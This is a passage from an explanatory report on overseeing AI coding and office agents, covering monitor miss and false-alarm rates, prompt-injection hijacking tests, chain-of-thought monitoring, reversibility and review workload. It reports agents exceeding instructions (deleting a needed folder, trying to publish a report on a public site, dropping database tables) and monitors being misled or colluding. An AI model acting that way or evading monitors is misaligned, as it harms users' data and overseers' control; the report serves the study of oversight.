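Random false alarms would almost never trigger this limit. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent would take 5,000 actions on average to collect twenty false alarms. So a call to the user usually means that the agent keeps attempting actions the monitor flags, or that the monitor misclassifies this user's work. The limit also matters because repeated attempts make it more likely that a harmful action gets through. If the monitor missed 17% of harmful attempts independently, at least one of three would get through 43% of the time. Similar attempts probably get similar results, so the true chance may be lower.

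If the agent finds a safe way to finish after the monitor blocks a dangerous action, someone who looks only at the final result may never learn about the block. In other cases the agent asks the user what to do. Anthropic describes one from its own offices, in which a report failed to upload to an internal drive and Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The monitor blocked this, and the user could then choose the next step.

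### Error rates and the problem of consent

In March Anthropic published error rates for three sets of actions:

| Actions tested | Type of error | Fast check alone | Both checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to send data outside | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

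The slow check removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also releases some dangerous actions that the fast check had stopped. Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number", but it is based on about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The test includes only actions that an employee refused or a later review flagged. Actions that nobody noticed are therefore missing, and if those are also harder for monitors to recognise, the miss rate in everyday use is higher.

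In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor correctly identified the action as dangerous but misclassified it as one the user had approved. For example, a request to "clean up" a set of proposed code changes doesn't clearly permit the agent to overwrite the project's shared history, and one earlier approval doesn't cover every similar action that follows. Anthropic tried rewording the monitor's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

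The same mistake is easy to make in the tidying run, because "Tidy the project" could reasonably cover deleting an unused folder. The developer knows what they meant by "tidy", which the monitor can only infer. They have no such advantage when judging an unfamiliar command. An approval prompt could use the developer's knowledge by asking what they intended instead of whether a command is safe.

Monitors can also miss a harmful command because the user asked for it. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two commands that auto mode allowed because they matched the user's request exactly. One ran a deployment tool that also overwrote part of the project's source code, and the other updated a database but also deleted three of its tables. The paper's alternative first runs each command in an isolated environment and gives the approving model a short report of what changed. In the database case,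 the report showed that the file had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes, which was enough to justify blocking the command. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the update.

These reports had a median size of 0.9 kilobytes, compared with 62.5 kilobytes for the raw record, and a typical decision took about three seconds with or without them. Two cases show that the method can work, but not how often it does. A trial run also can't safely send a real payment or email.

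### Changes since March

Anthropic first offered auto mode as a research preview to customers on its Team plan. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, it is now the built-in starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every plan, and the monitor uses a newer default model, Claude Sonnet 5. The monitor also reviews messages between agents before the harness delivers them. If the checking server gives no verdict on an action, the harness denies the action. Bainbridge worried about who would notice when an alarm failed. In this design, a monitor failure stops the work, so somebody is likely to notice.

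Another change is that the monitor should now block an agent from sending code or secrets outside, even if the user has asked for it. Users who want to do this must run the command themselves or leave auto mode. The monitor also gets more information before some destructive commands, such as which files have unsaved changes that the command could discard.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the monitor with invented attacks before and after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic reports that the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one caught.

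This result doesn't replace the 17% miss rate for real cases of overreach, and neither does the 89% of commands that the monitor blocked in the experiment with 1,053 testers. Invented attacks and clearly dangerous commands are a poor test of whether the monitor can tell if an instruction to "tidy" permits deletion. Anthropic's August announcement doesn't give a newer miss rate for real cases.

### How many alarms are real

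Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 10 of them harmful. A monitor that misses 17% of harmful actions and flags 0.4% of harmless ones would catch about 8 harmful actions, miss about 2, and flag about 40 harmless ones. A person reviewing every alarm would read about 48 actions instead of 10,000, about one in six of them harmful. At 15 seconds per action, that would take about 12 minutes instead of nearly 42 hours.

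If *p* is the share of actions that are harmful, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

*p*(1 − *m*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*].

The result depends heavily on how common harm is:

| Harmful actions per 10,000 | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 40 | 2% |
| 10 | 8.3 | 1.7 | 40 | 17% |
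| 100 | 83 | 17 | 40 | 68% |

The two error rates come from different datasets, one of ordinary work and one of selected failures, and the number of harmful actions is invented. An organisation would have to measure all three on its own agents' work to know how many of its alarms are real.

The example also shows why a slow check is worthwhile. With the fast check alone, a person would face about 860 alarms, and about one in 92 would be real. The slow check removes about 810 of those alarms but misses roughly one more harmful action.

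Filtering should also make harmful actions easier to spot, because it raises their share of what the person reviews from one in 1,000 to one in six, and people miss fewer targets when targets are common. The person could spend two minutes on each alarm and finish in just over an hour and a half. But someone who reads only the alarms never sees the two harmful actions that the monitor missed. Even a perfect reviewer would catch no more than 83% of the harmful actions, and one who recognised three-quarters of the real alarms would catch 62%.

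The number of alarms is a poor measure of their accuracy. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, included a refusal, and treats this as evidence that the monitor is useful. But with a false alarm rate of 0.4% and 26 checked actions per session, false alarms alone would produce a refusal in about 10% of sessions.

### Blocking before or flagging afterwards

OpenAI's monitor for its coding agent Codex also blocks actions in advance, but it checks fewer of them. Codex normally works in a *sandbox*, an area with limited access to files and the network, and the monitor reviews only requests to do something outside it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI:

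- 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and ran without review;
- 713 went outside it with the monitor's approval;
- 7 met a refusal, after which the agent found a safer alternative in 4 cases and stopped to ask the user in 3.

Manual approval would have interrupted someone for all 720 requests to leave the sandbox. But the monitor can't catch harm within the sandbox. If the survey folder were in the agent's permitted workspace, Codex could delete it without review.

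OpenAI found that the monitor approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. This suggests few false alarms, although users who approve by reflex may have allowed some actions that should have been refused. The monitor also caught 90.3% of invented cases of overreach. Trębacz and colleagues found in testing that people and automated attackers could sometimes mislead it, and they warn against treating it as a guarantee of security.

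In a test commissioned by Anthropic, the outside company Trajectory Labs tried to hijack agents with instructions hidden in the material they read, both with and without a monitor that could block the agents' actions. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19% of the time when the agent had full access and 5.8% of the time with OpenAI's monitor. OpenAI has since released a newer version of that monitor. Attacks on the three Claude models tested succeeded 0.09% of the time without auto mode and never with it. Because the Claude models resisted nearly every attack without their monitor, the test shows little about how much it adds.

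*Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) describes an internal Google DeepMind prototype that reviews agents' actions afterwards and passes suspicious findings to people. The prototype has analysed a million coding tasks, and most of the events it flagged came from agents that misunderstood an instruction or pursued a user's goal too eagerly. Google used the results to build a live monitor for its Gemini Spark agent, so that the company can respond to problems such as accidental deletion as they occur.

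A monitor that runs after the agent finishes can run slowly and check the whole run, including what each action led to. Its false alarms don't interrupt the agent, but people still have to review them. If an agent did a million tasks of 30 actions each and the monitor wrongly flagged 0.4% of the actions, reviewers would face 120,000 false alarms. At two minutes each, reviewing them would take 4,000 hours, or about two years of one person's work.

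A blocking monitor has to decide while the agent waits, before anyone knows the action's consequences. If the agent took two steps a minute, a three-second check on every action would lengthen a run by about 10%. The increase would be less than 1% if only 7.2% of actions needed a check, as in OpenAI's snapshot.

Shah and Flynn would choose between the two methods based on the possible harm. They would review low-risk, reversible actions after a delay and fix any problems soon afterward, but block particularly dangerous actions before they run. In effect, how fast the monitor must work depends on how much time there is to intervene.

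Automated monitoring systems are measured by the share of activity they cover, the share of misbehaviour they catch and the time they take to respond. Losses at each stage compound. Suppose monitors cover 90% of agents' work and flag 80% of the harm there, and reviewers recognise 75% of what they receive. People then identify only 54% of the harm, some of it too late. OpenAI's monitors covered none of the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach.

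### Monitoring actions and written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called the *chain of thought*, before they act. This text may show a monitor why an agent is about to do something. For example, an agent might write that the user probably wants to keep a folder but that deleting it would make the project look tidier. The deletion command alone would not reveal this problem. A monitor that reads only actions can still catch a dangerous command when the reasoning sounds innocent or is missing.

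Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, acknowledge that a model's written reasoning often doesn't reflect what the model is doing, but say this happens mostly on easy tasks that it could complete without writing any reasoning. On a task that needs a lot of reasoning, the model has to work through the problem in text to succeed, so the text should contain useful information. The argument is strongest for complicated misbehaviour, such as a long plan to avoid detection. It is weaker for the tidying run, since deleting a folder takes hardly any reasoning.

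A monitor may also be unable to understand a model's written reasoning. Shah and Farquhar say this reasoning is readable now because models are trained on ordinary human language. A developer could make it less readable by rewarding reasoning that merely looks acceptable. For this reason, OpenAI, which already monitors reasoning in its internal agents, tries to avoid putting strong training pressure on it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, called this kind of monitoring promising but imperfect and warned that it might be fragile.

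*Monitoring Monitorability*, a 2026 conference paper, found that monitors did better with the agent's chain of thought than with its actions alone, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. Seeing the reasoning also helped weaker monitors check stronger agents. Anthropic found that its blocking monitor did better without the agent's explanations, but the tasks differ. Anthropic removed the agent's messages and tool results from a monitor that mainly judges whether a user authorised an action. An agent's claim that the user agreed is poor evidence of authorisation, while its reasoning may be good evidence that it is cheating on a test.

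An agent's reasoning can still mislead a monitor that reads it. Anthropic's after-the-fact monitor, for example, accepted Mythos 5's belief that its environment was simulated. Anthropic regards monitoring reasoning and monitoring actions as complementary. Running the two separately would keep a persuasive explanation from affecting the check on the action.

Experts disagree about how well developers could manage with action monitoring alone. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a May 2026 report that drew on 25 interviews, lists this among the main disagreements. Developers can tolerate some loss of readable reasoning if watching and blocking actions is enough to prevent harm; otherwise, they need stronger evidence before release that the model itself behaves well. The report found that existing oversight methods largely worked but relied on properties of current models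 that were likely to erode.

In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties monitors depend on were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. The same monitor may therefore have a higher miss rate on the next generation of agents than on the one it was tested on.

### Do monitors extend human oversight or replace it?

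One argument that monitors extend human oversight is that a person can't properly review 10,000 actions but can think carefully about 48 of them. Fatigue also doesn't affect a monitor during a long session, and people still decide what it should block. In Claude Code, users can write rules that always forbid an action or always require their approval, and Anthropic applies these rules before the monitor runs. A developer could use such a rule to keep approving every deletion personally while the monitor handles the rest.

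The developers' own descriptions also support the case that monitors replace oversight. Anthropic calls its monitor a substitute for a human approver, and the title of the OpenAI paper refers to review "without synchronous human oversight". In OpenAI's snapshot, 3 of 10,000 actions led to a question for a person. By Baum and Laux's test, users of auto mode are no longer in the loop for most actions, because the work would proceed without them, and they are on the loop only if they are watching.

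The person may also be less prepared when the monitor calls. After three refusals, the user has to reconstruct a run they haven't followed, possibly in a project they no longer know well. A driver who has to take over from an automated car faces a similar problem, except that the agent waits. Including the evidence in the alarm could help, but more explanation isn't always better. In a study of fact-checking, Shah and Farquhar found that evidence gathered by an AI helped human raters a lot, but also showing them the AI's reasoning and confidence could make them trust it too much and reduced their accuracy.

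Most users probably lose little when the monitor replaces their approvals, since Anthropic's testers caught few of the dangerous commands that the monitor missed. Users who did read each command lose more, as do organisations that treat the monitor as a reason to stop assigning anyone to watch. A monitor extends human oversight when its alarms go to a person with the time and authority to act, but replaces human decisions when nearly every refusal goes back to the agent instead and nobody reviews the refusals later.

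#### Who checks the monitor

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) notes that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood. Reading a small sample of the actions a monitor allowed is a weak test. In the example with 10,000 actions, a person who read 500 of the unflagged ones would have only about a 10% chance of finding at least one of the two misses. Testing the monitor on planted cases is much more informative. With 500 realistic cases and a miss rate of 17%, the margin of error on that rate would be about three percentage points, compared with roughly ten for Anthropic's 52 real cases.

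The test cases have to resemble the failures that matter, including ambiguous requests. They should also come from someone who didn't build the monitor, as Apollo's unseen attacks did. OpenAI also tracks how often users override its monitor, which can reveal false alarms but not harmful actions that both the monitor and the user allowed.

A second AI model can check the first, but the two may share weaknesses. A critic quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026) warned that the arrangement would fail if a monitor protected the agent it was supposed to watch. Even a monitor that was not protecting the agent could miss its mistakes, for example if the two models were trained in similar ways and both took "tidy" to mean "delete". Testing the agent and monitor together on planted cases would expose these shared errors, which separate error rates would not reveal.

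## Making the agent wait: pauses, limits and reversible actions

A rule that keeps deleted folders for 30 days saves the survey answers even if the agent, its monitor and a hurried developer all interpret "tidy" as "delete". The rule works because nobody has to notice the mistake the day it happens. Other measures of this kind make the agent wait, limit what it can do or hold back the effects of its actions, so that people have time to think about the few actions that need it.

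### Approval only for irreversible actions

Agents can save people's attention by asking them only about actions that nobody can undo. Anthropic's February study of agent use suggests that these are rare. Claude classified 0.8% of 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents as irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

At that rate, 8 of every 1,000 actions need human review. Spending five minutes on each of those would take 40 minutes, while spending 15 seconds on every action would take 250. An agent that takes two steps a minute would request a review about once an hour, and the reviewer would have time to read what led up to the request.

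The saving depends on sorting the actions correctly:

| How well the harness sorts 1,000 actions | Actions sent to a person | Time at five minutes each | Irreversible actions nobody checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfectly | 8 | 40 minutes | 0 |
| Also sends 1% of reversible actions | 18 | 90 minutes | 0 |
| Also sends 5% of reversible actions | 58 | 290 minutes | 0 |
| Misses a quarter of irreversible actions | 6 | 30 minutes | 2 |

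Sending 5% of the reversible actions to reviewers by mistake makes the method slower than glancing at everything. The version in the last row takes the least time but lets irreversible actions through, and a company that used reviewers' workload to judge its sorting would prefer it.

Imperfect sorting may work better than constant prompts. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. A reviewer who sees three-quarters of the harmful irreversible actions has to recognise 18% of those to match that rate. That seems achievable in five minutes, but Anthropic's experiment didn't test it.

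The 0.8% figure is rough because Claude judged each call separately and couldn't always tell a real action from a test. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where developers can undo most file edits. An agent that answers customers' emails would take irreversible actions much more often. If 5% of its actions were irreversible, spending five minutes on each would again take 250 minutes per 1,000 actions.

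Whether an action is reversible also depends on circumstances that the command doesn't show. Deleting the survey folder was reversible only until midnight. An agent that makes a private folder public can make it private again a minute later, but can't recall the copies that people have downloaded.

### Plans, batches and questions

Approving a plan before the agent starts can prevent a whole run in the wrong direction, and it takes one review, however many steps follow. People do read plans, since Claude Code's users reject 39% of them. However, reviewing the plan can't catch a wrong argument in a later command. If a user approves "delete the test accounts created last week" and the agent later enters the wrong date, it deletes real accounts even though the plan was sensible.

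The harness can reduce this risk by enforcing the plan. If the plan lists 14 accounts to delete, the harness can block the deletion of any other account. The user then has more to read at the start, and the agent has to go back to the user whenever it finds something the plan didn't cover.

In batch review, the agent finishes a unit of work and shows all the changes together before they take effect. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this because people can judge related actions better as a group. A reviewer might see from the whole batch that the agent would delete the only folder with data in it. But reviewers can easily skim a large batch, and rejecting a batch wastes all the work that depended on it. Batch review also can't cover an email or a payment unless the harness holds it until the review.

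Agents can also stop to ask the user for input. Anthropic found that Claude Code did this more often than users interrupted it. It stopped more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The most common reason was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Another 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting.

These questions take little time when the user is present, and the user knows what the request meant. But they help only when the agent recognises that it is unsure. The tidying agent had concluded from its search that nobody needed the folder, so it saw no reason to ask. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

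### Limits, undo periods and stop controls

A limit on steps or spending restricts the damage from a repeated mistake. An agent stuck in a loop halts after 50 steps, for example, instead of running all night. However, the limit also halts legitimate long tasks partway through. A step limit does not prevent a single harmful step near the start, such as step 13 of the tidying run.

Spending limits have to cover the total as well as each purchase. With a limit of €100 per purchase, ten agents that each make 20 purchases can spend €20,000 without breaking the rule. A shared daily limit of €500 would stop them much earlier, but it could also block an important purchase if other agents had already spent the money.

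Delaying an agent's actions gives people more time to intervene. If a mail program holds an agent's messages for 15 minutes instead of 10 seconds, a person who notices a mistake after five minutes can still cancel the message, but every legitimate message also arrives 15 minutes late. If nobody checks the queue, the delay only postpones the harm, so the designer has to decide whether unreviewed messages are sent or held when the time is up.

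Undoing an agent's work is harder than restoring its files. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* warns that an agent restored to an earlier point can repeat actions it has already completed, including payments. Ordinary software avoids this by attaching the same identifier to a repeated request, so that the bank recognises the duplicate. A restored agent writes its request again, possibly in different words, so an identifier calculated from the new request may not match the original one. The harness therefore needs its own record of the outside actions that have already gone through.

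A stop button prevents further steps, but a person still needs to know when to press it. Stopping can also leave work half done. If an agent has copied half of a customer database to a new system and switched off the old one, stopping it immediately may be worse than letting it finish. A stop control should therefore block new operations, finish or reverse the current one, and stop any helper agents.

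### What happened in financial markets

Stock and futures exchanges deal with programs that act far faster than people. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within minutes. The crash involved the E-mini, a contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index.

The trouble grew when a fund manager's program began to sell E-minis. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders bought the contracts and resold them, often to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

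| Time in New York | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 2:32 pm | The large seller's program is at work |
| 2:42–2:47 pm | The Dow Jones share index falls 573 points |
| 2:45:28 pm | After the E-mini falls 12.75 points in about half a second, an automatic control pauses trading in it for five seconds |
| After the pause | The E-mini rises by more than 40 points, while buyers become scarce in individual stocks |
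| 2:51 pm | The seller's program stops, having continued to sell into a rising market |

The timings come from FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, testimony by the SEC (the US securities regulator), and Duffy's (2010) Senate testimony for CME, which runs the exchange where the E-mini trades.

#### Why a five-second pause could help

Five seconds was too short for a person to investigate anything. If the pause helped, it did so by interrupting a chain reaction between programs. Many traders place stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price falls to a set level, and each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. FIA, a futures industry body, explains that the pause let new orders arrive and match the waiting sales. CME Group (2010) credits the pause with the recovery that followed.

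CME was judging its own safeguard, and we can't tell from one pause what prices would have done without it. The recovery began immediately after the pause, which supports CME's account. But the pause applied only to the E-mini, and individual stocks had a separate shortage of buyers. Even in the E-mini, the number of waiting orders remained much lower than before, although the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal.

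The Dow fell as much as 9.16% from the previous day, which, according to the SEC, was not enough to trigger the market-wide halt then in force. Regulators later tightened the rule. For most of the trading day, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 now pauses trading across US stock exchanges for 15 minutes. This gives people time to make a decision, but only after a large fall.

#### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

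On 1 August 2012, a faulty program at the US broker Knight Capital turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what staff could see at the time. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

A technician had failed to install new software on one of eight servers, and old code on that server kept sending orders after customers had received all their shares. From 8:01 am, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. Knight hadn't designed these as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

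When the market opened, senior staff at Knight saw an unusually large position building up. Their monitoring screen didn't show the limits, raise alarms or block orders, and it fell behind as trading increased. While the program kept trading, technicians tried to fix it by removing the new software from the seven servers that had it, which spread the fault to those servers. Knight had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a failing system, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

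People were on the loop throughout, and some saw the problem within minutes. They had too little information to identify the cause, and no limit stopped the orders while they looked for it. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to the system that sent orders. Knight accumulated about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions in 45 minutes, an average of roughly $2.5 million a second. At that rate, a $2 million limit that blocked further orders would have stopped the program in about a second.

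The SEC already required such limits. Its market access rule, adopted in November 2010, makes brokers block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital thresholds, and orders that look mistaken because of their price, size or repetition. The thresholds must apply to the firm's total exposure as well as to single orders. When Knight's staff reviewed the firm's controls in 2011, they concluded that the controls met the rule, but they didn't consider what would happen if the order program itself failed.

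#### Trading agents in simulation

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) tested similar controls on simulated traders built from language models. A fall in prices that began elsewhere reached 17.3% when 400 agents based on DeepSeek made a decision every 240 seconds, and 35.9% when they decided every 60 seconds. Combining an automatic halt with limits on each agent's losses reduced the fall to 9.2%.

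One drawback was that the halts also occurred when there was no crash. In an ordinary hour, the most sensitive setting reported stopped the DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average, and a less sensitive one stopped them 0.2 times. Agents based on Gemini, which moved prices more, were stopped 2.4 and 1.5 times. A company would have to choose the setting separately for each model.

The study also recommends that an agent that reaches its limit should stop trading and keep what it holds, since many agents selling at once would deepen the crash. Outside trading, too, a limit that leaves an agent idle is usually safer than one that makes it try to repair the damage, because the repair may spread the fault, as Knight's did.

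#### Where the comparison breaks down

An exchange can pause all trading in a contract because every order passes through its system. But AI agents act through mail servers, databases and websites that belong to different organisations. Reid and colleagues point out that once agents work across these boundaries, no single organisation's controls can cover every failure. If a supplier's agent has already acted on a message from a company's agent, the company can stop only its own agent.

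Markets also have a price, which gives a quick, shared signal of trouble. No similar signal would have appeared when the tidying agent deleted the folder. It is easy to set a limit on the price or size of a share order, but no simple number separates a useful deletion from a harmful one.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes "circuit breakers" for large groups of agents, triggered by signs such as a sudden rise in transactions between agents or one group taking over a shared resource. The response could range from slowing a few very active agents to pausing all non-essential activity, and full operation would resume only after a person or an automated system had classified the problem. Circuit breakers could have helped when traffic from OpenAI agents overloaded a server in July, but they wouldn't detect a single deletion that caused no unusual activity.

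Pausing an agent is usually less disruptive than pausing a market, because most office tasks can wait, while stopping a market for an hour affects everyone who needs to trade.

### How deployed systems limit their agents

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 306 people who build agents, 86 of whom had a system in use or in a pilot, and interviewed 20 teams. Of the 60 who answered a question about autonomy, 68% said their agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% said fewer than five.

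The interviewed teams narrowed what their agents could do in several ways:

- An agent that investigates faults in running software could read the systems but not change them, and wrote a report for an engineer.
- Agents with permission to make changes worked in a sandbox first, where fixed rules checked the result.
- Some agents had only the permissions of the employee they were helping.
- Agents that dealt with customers often followed a fixed order of steps, with mandatory approval at critical ones.

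In 16 of the 20 cases, people had laid out the sequence of tasks in advance. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it did so in a sandbox. The teams gave up some capability in return for control. There was also often time to wait for a person, since 66% of the surveyed systems could take minutes or longer to respond.

The survey shows what cautious design looks like, but not how common it is now, because Pan and colleagues recruited partly through their own professional networks and collected the data between April and November 2025. Coding agents now often take more than 100 steps in a run. The survey also doesn't show whether frequent stops prevented harm, since a person who intervenes every ten steps may still approve actions without reviewing them.

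*Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* (2026) is a company's account of its own software work with agents. People intervened an average of 2.9 times per request (median two), mostly to guide the work, clarify requests and review results.

### How much review a reliability target takes

A step limit determines when a person gets involved, but not how much review is needed to reach a given level of reliability. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) estimated the amount of review needed for 16 agents that audit medical records. One question was whether an intensive care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each agent gave a verdict and a confidence level. Verdicts below a chosen confidence level went to a clinician, and the rest were accepted without review.

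If *c* is the share of verdicts accepted without review, *a* the share of those that are right, and *h* the share of reviewed cases that end up right, the reliability of the whole arrangement is

*ca* + (1 − *c*)*h*.

Chatrath and colleagues used 375 cases to set each agent's confidence threshold and another 375 to test it. They required statistical evidence that at least 76% of final verdicts would be right.

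| Agent's model | Right without help | Cases reviewed | Estimated final reliability | Lowest reviewer success that meets the target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 68% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 21.3% | 84.3% | 66% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | Target not met |

The agents based on Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate on their own, but the GPT-5.4 agent needed about a third more reviews because its stated confidence was a worse guide to which verdicts were wrong. That is 96 extra reviews for every 1,000 cases, or 16 hours of a clinician's time at ten minutes each.

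The two arrangements met the same target but weren't equally reliable. If an agent states only a few levels of confidence, its users have few thresholds to choose from and may have to review more than the target requires. At the extreme, Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five levels and met the target only when a clinician reviewed every case.

No one reviewed any cases in the study, so Chatrath and colleagues assumed that 90% of reviewed cases would end up right. If the true figure were 75%, Sonnet 5 would still meet the target but GPT-5.4 would not. The more cases an arrangement sends to people, the more it depends on how well those people review them.

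Relying on stated confidence has the same weakness as waiting for an agent to ask. Some Gemini models claimed 100% confidence in up to 73% of cases, and no confidence threshold can separate the errors from the correct verdicts in those cases. The method also reviews finished verdicts that nobody has acted on yet. An agent that sends emails while it works would need a decision before each email, and each intervention could change what it did next.

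### Testing and protecting reviewers

A company can measure how good its reviewers are by planting errors for them to find. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses one should take a break, change tasks or get more training. They would test agents in a similar way, for instance by asking an agent to summarize a deleted file to see whether it admits that it can't.

A reviewer who catches 15 of 20 planted errors has an estimated catch rate of 75%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 91%. At one planted error a week, collecting even those 20 results takes almost five months. A team of ten, with one planted error each per week, would produce 20 results in two weeks, which is enough for a rough check on the team without singling anyone out.

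Companies could also watch for warning signs in everyday work. Mitchell and colleagues propose tracking whether reviews get shorter while approvals stay the same, whether people disagree with the agent less as they tire, and whether they still ask for more information when the stakes rise. None of these signs proves carelessness, and neither does the finding that reviewers commented less on agents' code over time.

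They also acknowledge that timing reviewers is workplace surveillance. A manager could reuse the data to judge performance, and reviewers who know they are being timed may leave a prompt open for a minute without reading it. The recorded times would then look better, though the reviewing would be the same. Reporting results only for teams and deleting individual timings quickly would reduce the harm, but would also make it harder to notice when one person needs a rest.

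Rotating the people who watch the agents helps them stay attentive, but each new person has to catch up on the work. If people changed places every 30 minutes and each needed 15 minutes to understand what the agents were doing, they would spend half of every watch catching up. Changing over between tasks avoids most of that loss. Very long runs may need overlapping shifts, so that the person leaving can explain the work to the one arriving.

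Mitchell and colleagues would also separate the reviewer from anyone who benefits when the agent's work is approved. The tidying developer had a reason to approve because he or she wanted the job finished. A colleague wouldn't have had that reason, but might not have known what the folder contained either. Review by a second person therefore makes most sense when an action is serious enough to justify explaining the background to that person.

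Another suggestion is for reviewers to record their own decision before they see the agent's, so that it doesn't influence them. The developer might list the folders that could be deleted, then compare the list with the agent's. This takes longer, and Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people may dislike systems that make them rely less on AI.

### Three views of what to change

The people who propose these measures disagree about which should come first. Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents wears people down, and they would redesign the work around the overseer. They do not think better-trained agents will soon make this unnecessary. They argue that an agent flexible enough to serve different people will sometimes fail because those people want conflicting things.

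Anthropic and OpenAI have handed most routine approvals to monitors. Anthropic argues that a legal requirement for people to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It prefers rules based on whether a person can watch effectively and intervene. It also reports that, from August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's staff doubled while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This suggests that fewer interventions need not mean worse work, although these figures don't measure harm.

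Many of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed chose instead to limit what the agent could do. Bainbridge's advice that a computer should work at a speed people can follow is a similar approach. Supporters of such limits accept that the agent will do less, or work more slowly, so that its mistakes are smaller and easier to undo.

The positions overlap. Mitchell and colleagues also propose automatic checks and limits on autonomy, and Anthropic lets users require approval for chosen actions. They disagree mainly about how far each measure can be trusted. Better working conditions may not help people catch enough dangerous commands, since Anthropic's testers missed most of them even early in a session. Monitors often misjudge what a user has agreed to. Narrowing what the agent is allowed to do avoids both problems, but only for harms that someone can name in advance, and it stops the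 agent from doing some useful work.

This makes narrowing the best first choice where it takes few resources. Keeping deleted folders for a month uses a little storage and protects them if a tired developer or a monitor makes a mistake. There is no equally simple protection for an email that an agent has to send to a client today. A person or a monitor has to judge whether to send it, and if a company wants a person to decide, it has to give them enough time and information to say no.
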